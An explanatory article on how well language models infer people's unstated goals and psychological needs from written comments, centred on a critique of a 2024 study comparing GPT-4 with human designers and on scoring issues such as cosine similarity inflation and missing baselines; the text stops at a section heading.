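# How well language models infer people's unstated goals and psychological needs

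## What are latent goals and psychological needs, and what would count as inferring them correctly?

A latent goal is something a person is trying to achieve but has not stated in the text others read. A psychological need is something more basic that a person requires for growth and well-being, such as having close relationships or acting by their own choice. Designers and market researchers have long guessed at both, mostly by talking to a few people at length. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process far more text than any interviewer, and researchers have begun to ask whether these models can make the same guesses from text alone.

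Even very ordinary text can leave the writer's needs unclear. *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) includes a comment about a portable charger, collected for an experiment comparing language models with human designers. The charger's owner likes its long battery life and its small size, which leaves room in a backpack, but complains that it runs down when unused. When asked what lay behind the comment, the owner wrote about staying connected and feeling safe knowing they could reach someone. A designer who read the comment also inferred connection and security, but added competence, impact, stimulation and not having to rely on other people. OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested being reachable and being organised and efficient. Given different instructions, it suggested self-reliance and being prepared. These readings are all reasonable, and the comment doesn't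 contain enough information to tell which is right.

A language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text a person gives it to respond to. In zero-shot use, the prompt describes the task but includes no worked examples, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*).

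### Do-goals, motor-goals and be-goals

Research on how people use products often sorts goals into do-goals, motor-goals and be-goals, terms that Hassenzahl, Burmester and Koller (2021) take from the psychologists Carver and Scheier in *User Experience Is All There Is*. A do-goal is the task a person wants done, such as making coffee for guests. Motor-goals are the steps toward it, such as opening the tin and switching on the machine. A be-goal is the person's reason for the task, meaning the kind of person they want to be or the life they want. The host may want to feel close to friends, or to impress them. For the charger's owner, keeping a phone running while travelling is a do-goal, filling the charger before the trip is a motor-goal, and staying connected is a be-goal.

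The do-goal is nearly explicit in the comment, but the be-goal is harder to infer because one task can serve many be-goals. Hassenzahl and colleagues describe a study that broke coffee-making into steps and then asked people why it was meaningful to them. Some enjoyed the ritual and thought every step mattered. Others wanted the best possible cup and cared about the steps that control quality. A third group liked the social occasion and cared about choosing beautiful cups and pouring. Knowing only that these people made coffee would not be enough to tell them apart, but someone who also knew which steps each person cared about would have a fair chance, and a written comment sometimes contains clues of that sort.

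### What makes something a need

People say they "need" a bigger battery or somewhere online to share family photos. Hassenzahl and colleagues call these functional demands. The psychological need behind sharing the photos is to feel close to one's family, and shared storage is only one way to meet it.

The best-known strict definition comes from self-determination theory. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, define needs as "innate psychological nutriments that are essential for ongoing psychological growth, integrity, and well-being". They name three: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (being close to others). By their test, something is a need if people do well when it is satisfied and badly when it is thwarted, whether or not they consciously value it. The wish for power, which the psychologist Henry Murray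 and his followers studied as a need, fails this test because plenty of people are healthy without much power.

Deci and Ryan imagine a man who sits down at a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in the music. He plays because the music interests him, not in order to feel autonomous. But he would get no pleasure from it if someone forced him to play or if the piece were beyond him, so his enjoyment depends on autonomy and competence. His goal is therefore different from the needs that playing meets, and a correct answer about one is not a correct answer about the other. A study that tests only whether a model can infer goals has not tested whether it can infer needs, and the same is true in reverse.

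Three needs are rather few to guide the design of a chair or an alarm clock. *Beyond Maslow's Pyramid* (Desmet and Fokkinga, 2020) gives designers a longer list, which researchers have since used to test language models.

| Need | What it means to have it met |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Being the cause of one's own actions and doing things one's own way |
| Beauty | Finding the world elegant and harmonious |
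| Comfort | Having an easy, relaxed life |
| Community | Belonging to a group that matters to one |
| Competence | Controlling one's surroundings and mastering challenges |
| Fitness | Having a strong, healthy, energetic body |
| Impact | Seeing one's actions make a difference |
| Morality | Acting on one's values in a world that seems moral |
| Purpose | Knowing what makes one's life worthwhile |
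| Recognition | Getting appreciation and respect |
| Relatedness | Having warm, trusting relationships |
| Security | Feeling safe from harm and threat |
| Stimulation | Having novelty and variety |

To be listed, a need had to be universal, not derived from another need, good for people when fulfilled and harmful when not, and at work in many situations and many kinds of behaviour. Desmet and Fokkinga reviewed six earlier lists using these criteria, merged the needs that overlapped, and discussed the rest until they agreed. They also gave each need four illustrative sub-needs, which make the needs look less distinct than they do in the table. For example, "peace of mind" comes under comfort, so the charger owner's wish to feel safe because help is a phone call away could go under security, comfort or relatedness, and two careful readers might well choose differently.

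A want is narrower than a need and belongs to a particular person and situation. The need for relatedness might lead one person to want weekends with friends and another to want to get on better with colleagues. Goals can be narrower still. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of picking up a glass, a goal hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. The paper reserves the word "motive" for things that drive people in their own right, such as the desire for water when thirsty.

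Evidence about someone's emotions or personality traits is at best indirect evidence about their needs. Hassenzahl, Eckoldt and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Moments of Meaning and Pleasure*, retell the story of a young woman on a trip to Dublin whose phone woke her in the early hours with a loving text from her boyfriend at home. The text made her happy because it met her need for relatedness. A program that detected only the happiness would have missed the need, because winning a chess game could have made her just as happy. Personality traits are lasting tendencies in how someone behaves, and they differ from person to person, whereas under the theories above everyone has the same basic needs. Traits and needs are easy to confuse because, as Talevich and colleagues note, motives are central to the meaning of many traits. But a model that correctly judges someone to be outgoing has not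 yet identified what that person wants from company.

### Psychologists disagree about the list

Huang and Desmet observe in *Needs Matter* that people understand the word "need" differently, which makes it harder for them to work together. The disagreement is about much more than vocabulary.

The most famous list of needs is Abraham Maslow's, from 1943. Its five levels are physiological needs, safety, social needs, esteem and self-actualization, which means developing one's full potential. Maslow held that a higher need stays dormant until a person has satisfied the lower ones. Desmet and Fokkinga reject this claim because people living in poverty still pursue love, esteem and beauty. They keep the idea of a small set of universal needs, which they support with Tay and Diener's study of more than sixty thousand people in 123 countries. They also criticize self-actualization as a catch-all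 for whatever did not fit into the other four levels.

Steven Reiss arrived at sixteen basic desires, which he measured with a 128-item questionnaire. Talevich and colleagues list them as power, curiosity, independence, status, social contact, vengeance, honor, idealism, physical exercise, romance, family, order, eating, acceptance, tranquility and saving. For their own study, Talevich and colleagues collected 161 motives from the literature and earlier studies, had 489 people in the United States sort them into piles by similarity, and ran a cluster analysis on the piles. The analysis produced three broad groups: meaning, communion (relations with other people) and agency (mastery and success). These groups are a good guide to which motives people consider similar, but they can't be used to identify needs in Deci and Ryan's sense, meaning those a person would suffer without.

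The choice of list partly determines which answer counts as correct. For example, a customer might write a furious review to get even with a seller. Reiss has a heading for revenge, while Talevich and colleagues group it with controlling other people. The thirteen needs don't include it, so a reader would have to choose morality or recognition instead. Deci and Ryan would probably treat the revenge as a substitute for a frustrated need. A model could therefore understand the customer correctly and still be marked wrong for using a different list from the one used for scoring.

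### Four ways to check an answer

Suppose a model answers that the charger's owner wants to stay connected. Researchers can check this in four ways, all of which have problems.

Researchers can check an inference against self-report, which is what people say about their own goals, needs or feelings. Psychologists call the closeness of the match between an observer's account and self-report empathic accuracy. Self-report seems a sound standard for do-goals, since people usually know what task they were trying to get done. It is less reliable for needs, because if needs matter whether or not people consciously value them, people can be wrong about their own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may correctly detect something the user is not aware of, and that the scoring will count it as a mistake. Their users had also just studied a brochure on the thirteen needs, so the self-reports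 partly used the researchers' vocabulary.

Trained readers, who have learned to score texts for needs, motives or values by a written scheme, do not depend on the writer's self-knowledge, so they are usually chosen to measure implicit motives, the needs that shape behaviour without a person's awareness. But trained readers also make mistakes. Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Traces to Measures* that human ratings are one more error-prone indicator of something nobody can observe directly. A model that copied the ratings exactly would copy their biases too.

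Later behaviour looks more objective, but it can be hard to interpret. If the owner cares most about being reachable, they should buy a replacement charger before the next long trip. But the same purchase would fit a love of gadgets or a job that demands constant email, and Desmet and Fokkinga stress that most behaviour serves several needs at once. Buying nothing would not refute the reading either because, according to Deci and Ryan, people whose psychological needs go unmet often stop trying to meet them directly and settle for substitutes.

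The last option is to write a test with a fixed answer. In the classic example, the false-belief task, a character puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone else moves the ball to a box, and the question is where the character will look for it on coming back. The story is written so that the basket is the correct answer. Such tests are easy to score, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, got 93% on one set of them, according to a study that Li and colleagues cite. They also cite work in which many openly available models failed after trivial changes to the task, and they warn that structured tests may make a model's social reasoning look more robust than it is. A character in a three-sentence story also has no needs beyond those the writer chose, so this kind of test cannot show whether a model would correctly infer an actual person's needs.

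None of the four standards is good enough alone. Self-report is the natural choice for goals. For needs, an inference is more trustworthy when it agrees with two standards that go wrong for different reasons, such as the person's own account and a trained reader's score.

### Getting the same answer twice

A model's reading of a text is repeatable if the model gives the same reading when asked again, and valid if the reading measures the state it is meant to measure. If a model reads the charger comment a hundred times and answers each time that the owner mainly wants a tidy backpack, its reading is perfectly repeatable but, by the owner's own account, wrong. Researchers can deliberately make answers repeatable. Zhu and colleagues, for example, set their models' "temperature", which controls how much chance affects word choice, to zero for two of their three methods so that the answers would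 stay fixed.

Consistency is still worth checking, because a measure that varies at random cannot track anything. Simons and colleagues recommend asking a model about the same quality in several different wordings and checking whether the answers agree before comparing them with anything outside the model. When they did this for attitudes in social media posts, such as how certain or how moralised an opinion was, the answers were highly consistent but only partly met the tests of validity. This evidence is indirect, because attitudes are not needs, but it shows in real data that a model's answers can be consistent without being fully valid.

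### Correlation and Cohen's kappa

Studies in this field mostly report two kinds of number. One is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Suppose five people rate how far a product met their need for relatedness on a scale from 1 to 7, and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model reads their comments and estimates their ratings as 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both sets average 3. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each person's difference from the average in one set by their difference in the other, and add up the products, which gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The squared differences add up to 10 in each set. The correlation is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.8.

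If two points were added to each of the model's scores, the correlation would still be 0.8, even though the model would overrate everybody. Correlation measures how well the model tells people apart, meaning whether it gives higher scores to people who report higher scores. It doesn't measure score closeness, which is how near the predicted scores are to the reported ones.

Hassenzahl and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.62 between how strongly an experience with technology fulfilled people's needs and how good it felt. Li and colleagues cite 0.443 as the highest correlation between GPT-4's personality interviews and standard questionnaires. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes along with the other, which is about 38% in the first case and 20% in the second.

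Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree, beyond what chance would produce, when sorting items into categories, such as whether or not a comment expresses a need for security. Suppose a model and a trained reader each go through 100 comments. Both say yes to the same 10 and no to the same 70, and they disagree on the other 20, with each saying yes to ten of them. They agree on 80% of comments. Each says yes 20% of the time, so two readers answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa measures only agreement, so even with a kappa of 1, both readers could be wrong about the person who wrote the comment.

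## Can a model tell what a product's user wants from one comment?

The comment about the portable charger comes from a study that directly tested whether language models can infer product users' unstated goals and needs. Zhu and colleagues, design researchers at universities in Singapore, the United States and Hong Kong, posted it in March 2024 and presented a refereed version that August at an American Society of Mechanical Engineers conference. They concluded that GPT-4 could infer users' goals and needs about as well as human designers. GPT-4 did score about as well as the designers, but it is much less clear what the scores mean, because someone who hadn't read the comments could also have scored well.

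The study used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, which are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. It is still worth examining in detail because other researchers could easily copy its method, and its weaknesses with it.

### How the experiment worked

Software can sort through thousands of online reviews, but it mostly picks out what reviewers say openly. Zhu and colleagues hoped a language model could combine that scale with the depth of an interview.

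They adapted a test from psychology. An article in HAMK Unlimited, the online journal of a Finnish university of applied sciences, describes its usual form. Researchers film a conversation between two people, such as a designer and a user. The user watches the film and notes the thoughts and feelings they remember having. The designer guesses what these were, and human judges rate how close the guesses came. In *Reading the User's Mind*, Chang-Arana, Surma-aho and colleagues (2020) gave designers a test of this kind and found that the designers consistently inferred thoughts and feelings about the design better than unrelated ones.

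The new version used a written comment instead of a conversation. Users reported their goals and needs rather than their passing thoughts, and a formula replaced the human judges.

Zhu and colleagues recruited 27 users through flyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the mailing lists of non-design departments. Each user wrote a comment of any length about a product they had recently bought or meant to buy soon for house cleaning, travel or digital entertainment, such as a vacuum cleaner, a suitcase or headphones. The users then read a brochure on the thirteen needs, wrote down their do-goals, motor-goals and be-goals, and rated how far these goals related to each need, from 1 ("not attributed at all") to 5 ("highly attributed"). The researchers discarded one poor response and kept the first eight in each product category, which left 24 comments, each with the writer's own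 account of their goals and needs.

Next, 25 designers studied the same brochure, read six comments each, and tried to work out what the users had written and how they had rated the needs. The researchers excluded one designer who hadn't followed the instructions and kept the first five responses to each comment. The final data contained 120 inferences from 20 designers.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same task with three kinds of prompt. With the standard prompts, the model inferred the user's goals and, separately, rated how strongly the comment related to each need. The "chain-of-thought" prompts broke the task into steps: the model first described the whole experience with the product as if it were the user, then inferred the goals from that description, and then used the goals to rate the needs. The "tree-of-thoughts" prompts followed the same steps, but the model produced five versions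 of each answer. For the description and for the goals, it voted five times on which version to carry forward, while each need got the most common of its five ratings. Each model read each of the 24 comments once with each method, which gave 2 × 3 × 24 = 144 inferences.

### Scoring the charger comment

To compare two written goals, Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

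The paper gives these scores for three attempts at the charger comment:

| Who made the inference | Do-goals | Motor-goals | Be-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer | 0.789 | 0.542 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4, standard prompts | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4, tree-of-thoughts prompts | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.363 |

All three did best on the do-goals, as expected, since the comment nearly states them. They all correctly inferred that the owner wanted to charge a phone on the go and carry something small. The motor-goals were harder. The owner wrote about charging the device fully before a trip, keeping a cable with it and getting 48 hours of use from it. None of the three guessed the cable, but GPT-4 with tree-of-thoughts prompts also suggested charging the device fully before packing it, and got the highest score of the three.

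The designer found both of the owner's be-goals, connection and security, but added about four the owner hadn't mentioned. GPT-4, with standard prompts, found only connection and added being organised. The two answers got almost the same score. A product team would want to know whether a reader found every goal that mattered and how many they added that didn't matter, but a single similarity score can't separate the two.

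Wording probably affects the scores too. GPT-4's two sets of do-goals have almost the same content (keep devices charged away from home and save space in the backpack), but one scored 0.797 and the other 0.673. The higher-scoring answer begins with "I aim to", like the owner's account, and is about as short. The other is longer, mentions power outlets and doesn't use the phrase. Wording can't fully explain the scores, because GPT-4's best motor-goals didn't copy the owner's phrasing either. But when two answers with almost the same meaning can score 0.12 apart, there is reason to give little weight to gaps of 0.01 or 0.02.

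Researchers have checked whether this sort of scoring agrees with human judgement, with mixed results. In *Predicting Empathic Accuracy from User-Designer Interviews*, Nguyen, Beck and Holtta-Otto (2023) called the similarity of embeddings "surprisingly promising" as a measure of how well designers had read users' thoughts, but training the system on human ratings didn't necessarily improve it. Two of them also worked on a larger comparison, *Large Language Models for Predicting Empathic Accuracy* (Fabunmi, Halgamuge and colleagues, 2025). It tested six embedding models on over 400 thoughts and feelings collected from users, each paired with a designer's guess and a human rating of the guess. This time training helped, though how much depended on the model and on how it combined the numbers for separate words into one list. Zhu and colleagues had chosen their model for its high performance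 on a general benchmark, but Fabunmi and colleagues warned that choosing a model for its reputation on general language tasks could lead to errors in judging a designer's empathy.

Descriptions of objects also provide indirect evidence. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people voted on which of two pairs of descriptions was more alike. Ada, an older OpenAI embedding model, matched the votes 83.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% and 64.8% for two alternatives. Cosine similarity therefore tracks meaning to some extent, but the choice of embedding model makes a large difference, and descriptions of objects are probably easier to compare than people's reasons for wanting things.

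One remedy is to check whether two answers make the same claim. *DialToM* (2026), which tests models on the mental states of people in dialogues, supplements its similarity scores by having another language model judge whether the AI's inference and the human one make the same core claim. The judge also decides whether both trace the mental state to the same cause or evidence in the conversation. For the charger, it would presumably find that "be self-reliant" and "stay connected" are different claims, even though both could be reactions to the battery running down. This is more informative than a similarity of 0.363, although the judge can make mistakes too.

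### What the study found

GPT-4 did about as well as the designers with all three kinds of prompt and scored higher on some of the goal tasks. GPT-3.5 did well on goals but was much weaker at rating needs, and in a few cases it didn't follow the instructions properly. Zhu and colleagues show each group's results as box plots without printing the averages, so the paper gives no exact figures for these differences.

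Neither chain-of-thought nor tree-of-thoughts prompting improved the results overall, which is a little surprising because working in steps often helps models with hard problems. In a math problem, the steps can draw out what follows from the question, but a model has to make up details about a stranger's trip. If an early step describes the charger's owner as self-reliant, the later steps will build on that. This may have happened with the be-goals that scored 0.363, though one example can't show that it happened in general.

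The researchers also expected longer comments to be easier to interpret because they should contain more information. They removed common words such as "the", counted the remaining words and checked whether that count correlated with accuracy. They found no significant correlation for the designers or either model. A weak correlation for GPT-3.5's need ratings with standard prompts came closest, but missed the usual 5% threshold. The researchers suggest that readers may rely mostly on what they already know about people and products, or that even the longest comments contained too little information to help.

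Both explanations are plausible, but the study was also too small to detect anything except a strong link. With 24 comments, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be significant. Length is also a poor measure of how much a comment reveals. Someone could write two hundred words about suction power without hinting at why a clean floor matters to them, while "I bought it so Mum can reach me" gives the buyer's reason in eight words.

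### A high score without reading the comment

Each set of need ratings is already a list of thirteen numbers, so Zhu and colleagues could compare the sets without an embedding model. They used cosine similarity again, and for these ratings we can work out exactly what a score means.

To calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, we multiply them item by item and add up the products. We then divide by the lengths of the two lists, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares:

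cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₃b₁₃) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a traveller rates the needs 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 5, 2, in alphabetical order from autonomy to stimulation. The highest ratings are for comfort and security, followed by autonomy and competence. These numbers are invented but plausible for a charger. They add up to 32 and their squares to 108, so the length of the list, treated as a vector, is √108, or about 10.39.

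Now suppose a reader ignores the comment and answers 3 for every need. The products add up to 3 × 32 = 96, and the length of the reader's list of answers is √(13 × 9), or about 10.82. The cosine similarity is 96 / (10.39 × 10.82), or about 0.85. The maximum is 1, so this score makes it look as if the reader understood the traveller's needs very well.

A reader who got every rating backwards would also get a respectable similarity score. Turning each 5 into a 1, each 4 into a 2 and so on gives 2, 4, 1, 5, 2, 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 3, 1, 4, which would mean that the traveller cares about morality and fitness and not at all about security. The products of the paired ratings add up to 84 and the two vector lengths multiply to 144, so the similarity is 0.58. The correlation between the two lists is −1, the lowest possible value.

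The scores are so high because all the ratings are positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever they contain, and if every rating is between 1 and 5, their cosine similarity can't fall below about 0.38. Correlation avoids this problem because it is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them. The paper doesn't give the formula, but they probably subtracted 1 and divided by 4, so that a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 1. The backwards reader's score then falls from 0.58 to 0.24, but the lazy reader's falls only from 0.85 to 0.70. Dividing by 5 would have left both scores unchanged, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers, but this is less likely because it gives numbers from 0.2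 to 1.

Other guesses about the same traveller show what the measure favours:

| Guess | Similarity, ratings from 1 to 5 | Similarity, ratings from 0 to 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for every need | 0.85 | 0.70 | Undefined |
| The traveller's ratings reversed | 0.58 | 0.24 | −1 |
| 5 for relatedness and security, 1 for the rest | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Ratings of a typical traveller | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

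The reader who picks out relatedness and security is partly right, since security is one of the traveller's two strongest needs and relatedness matters somewhat. But this reader scores lower than the lazy one on both scales, because the lazy reader is never off by more than two points, while the thoughtful reader gave comfort, autonomy and competence the lowest rating. A reader can therefore score higher by spreading the ratings around than by committing to particular needs. A similarity score can't show whether GPT-4 did this.

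The last row is more worrying. It uses another invented list, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 3, meant to represent what travellers in general might say. A reader who gave this answer for every traveller would score extremely well here without reading anything. The correlation is also high, so switching to correlation would catch the lazy reader but not this one.

### The missing baselines

A model's score means little until we know what a baseline guess, made without using the individual's text, would have scored. Zhu and colleagues compared the models with designers but didn't report any such baseline. They could have added one without recruiting anyone else.

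One check is to score the flat guess by giving every need a 3 for each of the 24 users and calculating the average similarity. If that average were 0.70 and GPT-4's were 0.72, GPT-4's ratings would contain hardly any information about the users. If GPT-4's average were 0.90 instead, the flat guess could not explain it. A line marking this baseline would make the paper's box plots much easier to interpret.

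The average profile is harder to beat. It guesses each user's ratings by averaging everyone else's, because including the user's own ratings would put part of the answer in the guess. It makes sense to calculate separate averages for cleaning, travel and entertainment products, since people rarely buy them for the same reasons. A model that does no better than the average profile may still be good at predicting what people generally want from travel products, which could be useful to a designer, but there would be no evidence that it had inferred anything about a particular traveller from the comment.

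Guessing the average profile also works well for needs that hardly vary. Zhu and colleagues note that morality isn't clearly involved in any of their three product categories, so they couldn't check whether the models can infer it. If almost every user rated morality at 1, a model could be right almost every time by assuming that people don't buy headphones for moral reasons. These correct guesses would still raise a score that combines all thirteen needs.

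The best test would compare each inference with what every user said about their own goals and needs, to see whether it matches the right person better than the wrong ones. GPT-4's answer about the charger's owner, for example, would also be scored against the other 23 users' statements. With 24 users, there are 24 × 23 = 552 wrong pairings for each method. If the right pairings averaged 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.79, the model would be giving everyone much the same answer.

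Some wrong pairings are too easy to be of much use. An answer about a phone charger won't resemble what someone wrote about a vacuum cleaner, and a model could detect the different products without inferring anything about either person. Comparing people within the same category is fairer, and leaves seven wrong partners for each user and 168 pairings in all. Comparing two people who own the same kind of charger would be better still, but a study with 24 products probably has few such pairs.

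This check works for both ratings and written goals, but it is more important for written goals. We can calculate what a flat guess would score on the ratings, but we can't work out from first principles what a score of 0.57 means for two sentences about be-goals. Suppose the designer's be-goals for the charger scored 0.57 against those of the charger's owner and 0.55 against those of a suitcase's owner. The 0.57 would look like the normal similarity between any two sentences about what travellers aspire to. If the score against the suitcase's owner were 0.25 instead, the 0.57 would look like real insight into the charger's owner.

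A model could fail the check even if it were right about every traveller. If all eight had the same needs, the correct answer for one would be correct for all of them, so no reader could do better with the right person than with the wrong one. The check shows whether there is evidence that the reader used the individual's words rather than prior expectations about products and their buyers. Zhu and colleagues link to a public repository for their code and data, so the check should take an afternoon and require no new experiment.

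### No significant difference doesn't mean equal

The claim that GPT-4 matched the designers is based partly on statistical tests that found no significant difference between them. Those results are consistent with equal performance, but they may also be consistent with a sizeable gap, especially if the study was small.

Suppose the designers' 120 sets of need ratings had an average similarity of 0.80 and GPT-4's 24 had an average of 0.78, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.10 in each group. If we treat every score as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.06 in the designers' favour to about 0.02 in GPT-4's. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gap of 0.06, which could matter a lot. If a flat guess made without reading the comment scores 0.70, the designers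 beat it by only 0.10, and a model that scores 0.06 below them loses more than half of that advantage.

To show that two groups are about equal, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 0.03, the imaginary study would fail, since a gap of 0.06 is still possible. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test. They would also have done better to compare GPT-4 with the designers comment by comment, because comments vary in difficulty and all five designers who read a hard one are likely to struggle.

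The results in GPT-4's favour also call for some caution. The paper compared six combinations of model and prompt with the designers on four things to infer (three kinds of goal, plus needs), making 24 comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, about one of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper doesn't mention any correction for this. The goals GPT-4 wrote may well have been closer to the users' than the designers' were, but some of that could come from chance or from phrasing that happened to resemble the users'.

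### Who the designers were

Few of the 20 "human designers" appear to have been professionals who study users for a living. They came from MIT departments such as mechanical engineering and architecture, or answered flyers on campus, and 14 were aged 25 or under. Most had at least some design experience. In user research, which is much closer to the task, four had no experience, five had little, and only two had a lot or called themselves experts.

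The designers also had to work without their usual methods. Normally they would ask someone why they carry a charger, and then ask why that mattered, but in the experiment they had only a comment. GPT-4 therefore matched fairly inexperienced designers on a task that designers would normally avoid. The result is useful to a company with ten thousand reviews and no time to call the people who wrote them, but we can learn very little from it about whether a model could replace an interview.

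The designers had an advantage, though, because they and the users were mostly young people connected with the same university. Zhu and colleagues point out that designers find it easier to understand users who share their experience and background. A student who has been stranded on a trip with a dead phone could guess why another student bought a charger almost without reading the comment. Both the designers and GPT-4 might have done worse with comments from retired farmers, and we can't tell from the study whose performance would have dropped more.

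Averages also make the human benchmark look steadier than it is. Li and Hölttä-Otto report in *Empathy Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that designers' accuracy varies a good deal between people and situations, even under carefully controlled conditions. A model that matches the average designer may not match a good designer or a team. With tree-of-thoughts prompts, GPT-4 could combine five attempts at rating the needs, but the designers were scored one at a time. Averaging the ratings of the five designers who read each comment would probably have cancelled out some of their individual mistakes.

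### People and models faced the same test

In the study's defense, the same formula scored both the designers' answers and GPT-4's. If it makes everyone's scores too high, that can't by itself explain why GPT-4 scored level with the designers. The formula also picked up some real differences, since GPT-3.5 did noticeably worse than the designers on needs. And a company deciding whether to use a model only needs to know whether it is worse than the person the company would otherwise ask, not how far either is from perfect.

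This reply is right that high scores alone don't undermine the comparison, but the designers and GPT-4 could have got the same average score in different ways. The designers might have made bold guesses, some very perceptive and some badly wrong, while GPT-4 gave every traveller sensible, middling ratings. A company looking for the unusual customer whose needs nobody has noticed would then get much more from the designers, even though the study found the two equal.

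It is also possible that neither the designers nor GPT-4 learned much from the comments. If the designers did no better than guessing the average profile for every user, GPT-4 could match them without any insight into individuals. GPT-3.5's poor ratings don't rule this out, because a model that misunderstands the instructions can do worse than that guess. The shared formula supports the claim that GPT-4 and these designers performed similarly on this task, but we would need the baselines to say that either could tell what individual users wanted.

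### Needs that the user can't report

So far we have treated the users' own accounts as the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can therefore lose marks for noticing a need that the user isn't aware of. The designer who thought the charger was partly about not having to depend on others may have lost marks this way. Perhaps the owner hates asking strangers for help but has never connected that with the charger.

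Some of GPT-4's low-scoring answers may be good inferences, but nobody can tell which ones, and someone could defend any wrong answer as a discovery about the user's unconscious. This possibility justifies collecting better evidence, but not raising any scores.

Using outside readers' judgments as the correct answers would raise the scores without solving the problem. *A Large Language Model Approach to Emotion and Evaluation Measurement* (2026) provides indirect evidence of this from emotions. It describes a model trained on texts by consumers who had also rated their own emotions. The model scored 81% on open-ended survey responses and more than 95% on Amazon and Yelp reviews labelled by third parties. (The measure, macro-F1, combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the categories.) The texts were different, so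 we can't attribute the whole gap to who supplied the labels. But outsiders' labels are probably easier to match, because outsiders can only label what they see in the text, which the model also sees.

Zhu and colleagues suggest asking the original users to judge the inferences. The charger's owner could then say whether "not having to rely on someone else" was nonsense, or was true but had never occurred to them.

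Users' approval is also an imperfect test, because people tend to accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves. Almost anyone would agree that they aspire to be "self-reliant and prepared". Li and Hölttä-Otto have a similar worry about designers, who may mistake a language model's fluent, plausible account of a user for real understanding and stop looking for ways in which that user differs from the usual pattern. The wrong-person check would help here too. Researchers could show the charger's owner several inferences, one based on the owner's comment and the others on other travellers' comments, without saying which was which. If the owner liked them all equally, their approval would reflect how agreeable the descriptions were more than how well the model had understood the owner.

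## How much of a guess comes from the person's own words?

Many people who buy a portable charger like to be organised, so a reader could guess this about the charger's owner without reading the comment. When GPT-4 suggested being organised, it may have used the remark about backpack space or relied on what travellers usually want, and its answer would look the same either way. Probability theory offers a way to separate the two sources, and researchers have built programs that do this.

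### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. For goals, it says:

P(goal | text) = P(text | goal) × P(goal) / P(text)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before anyone read the text. The likelihood, P(text | goal), is how probable it is that someone with this goal would write the text. The posterior is how probable the goal is after reading, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(text), the overall probability of the text.

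For the charger, we assume that buyers have only two possible main goals, and we use invented numbers. Before reading the owner's comment, we think there is a 70% chance that a buyer mainly wants to be organised and a 30% chance that they mainly want to feel safe because they can reach someone. A buyer who wants to feel safe is slightly more likely to write a comment like the owner's.

| Main goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
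|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be organised | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.66 |
| Feel safe because I can reach someone | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.34 |

The last two products add up to 0.106, and 0.036 / 0.106 is about 0.34. The comment raises the probability of safety only from 0.30 to 0.34, so the best guess is still being organised, which a reader would also have guessed without the comment.

Suppose the owner adds that they once got stranded with a dead phone, and that 1% of buyers who want to be organised would add this, compared with 10% of those who want to feel safe. The old posteriors become the new priors, so the products are 0.66 × 0.01 = 0.0066 for organisation and 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.034 for safety. The probability of safety rises from 0.34 to 0.034 / 0.0406, or about 0.84, a far larger change than the rest of the comment produced.

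The likelihood ratio determines how far the text moves the guess. It is 1.2 for the original comment and 10 for the remark about getting stranded. Three paragraphs on charging speed would have a ratio of 1 if both kinds of buyer were equally likely to write them, which may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found no effect of comment length.

Relying on the prior, like guessing the average profile, can work well when the evidence is weak, but the guesses will vary less than people's actual goals. The prior also has to be right. If 70% of buyers wanted safety instead, the same comment would give safety a probability of 0.74. A plausible guess can therefore rest almost entirely on what people usually want, and a company would be wrong to treat such a guess as a discovery about one customer.

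### Language models as a source of possible goals

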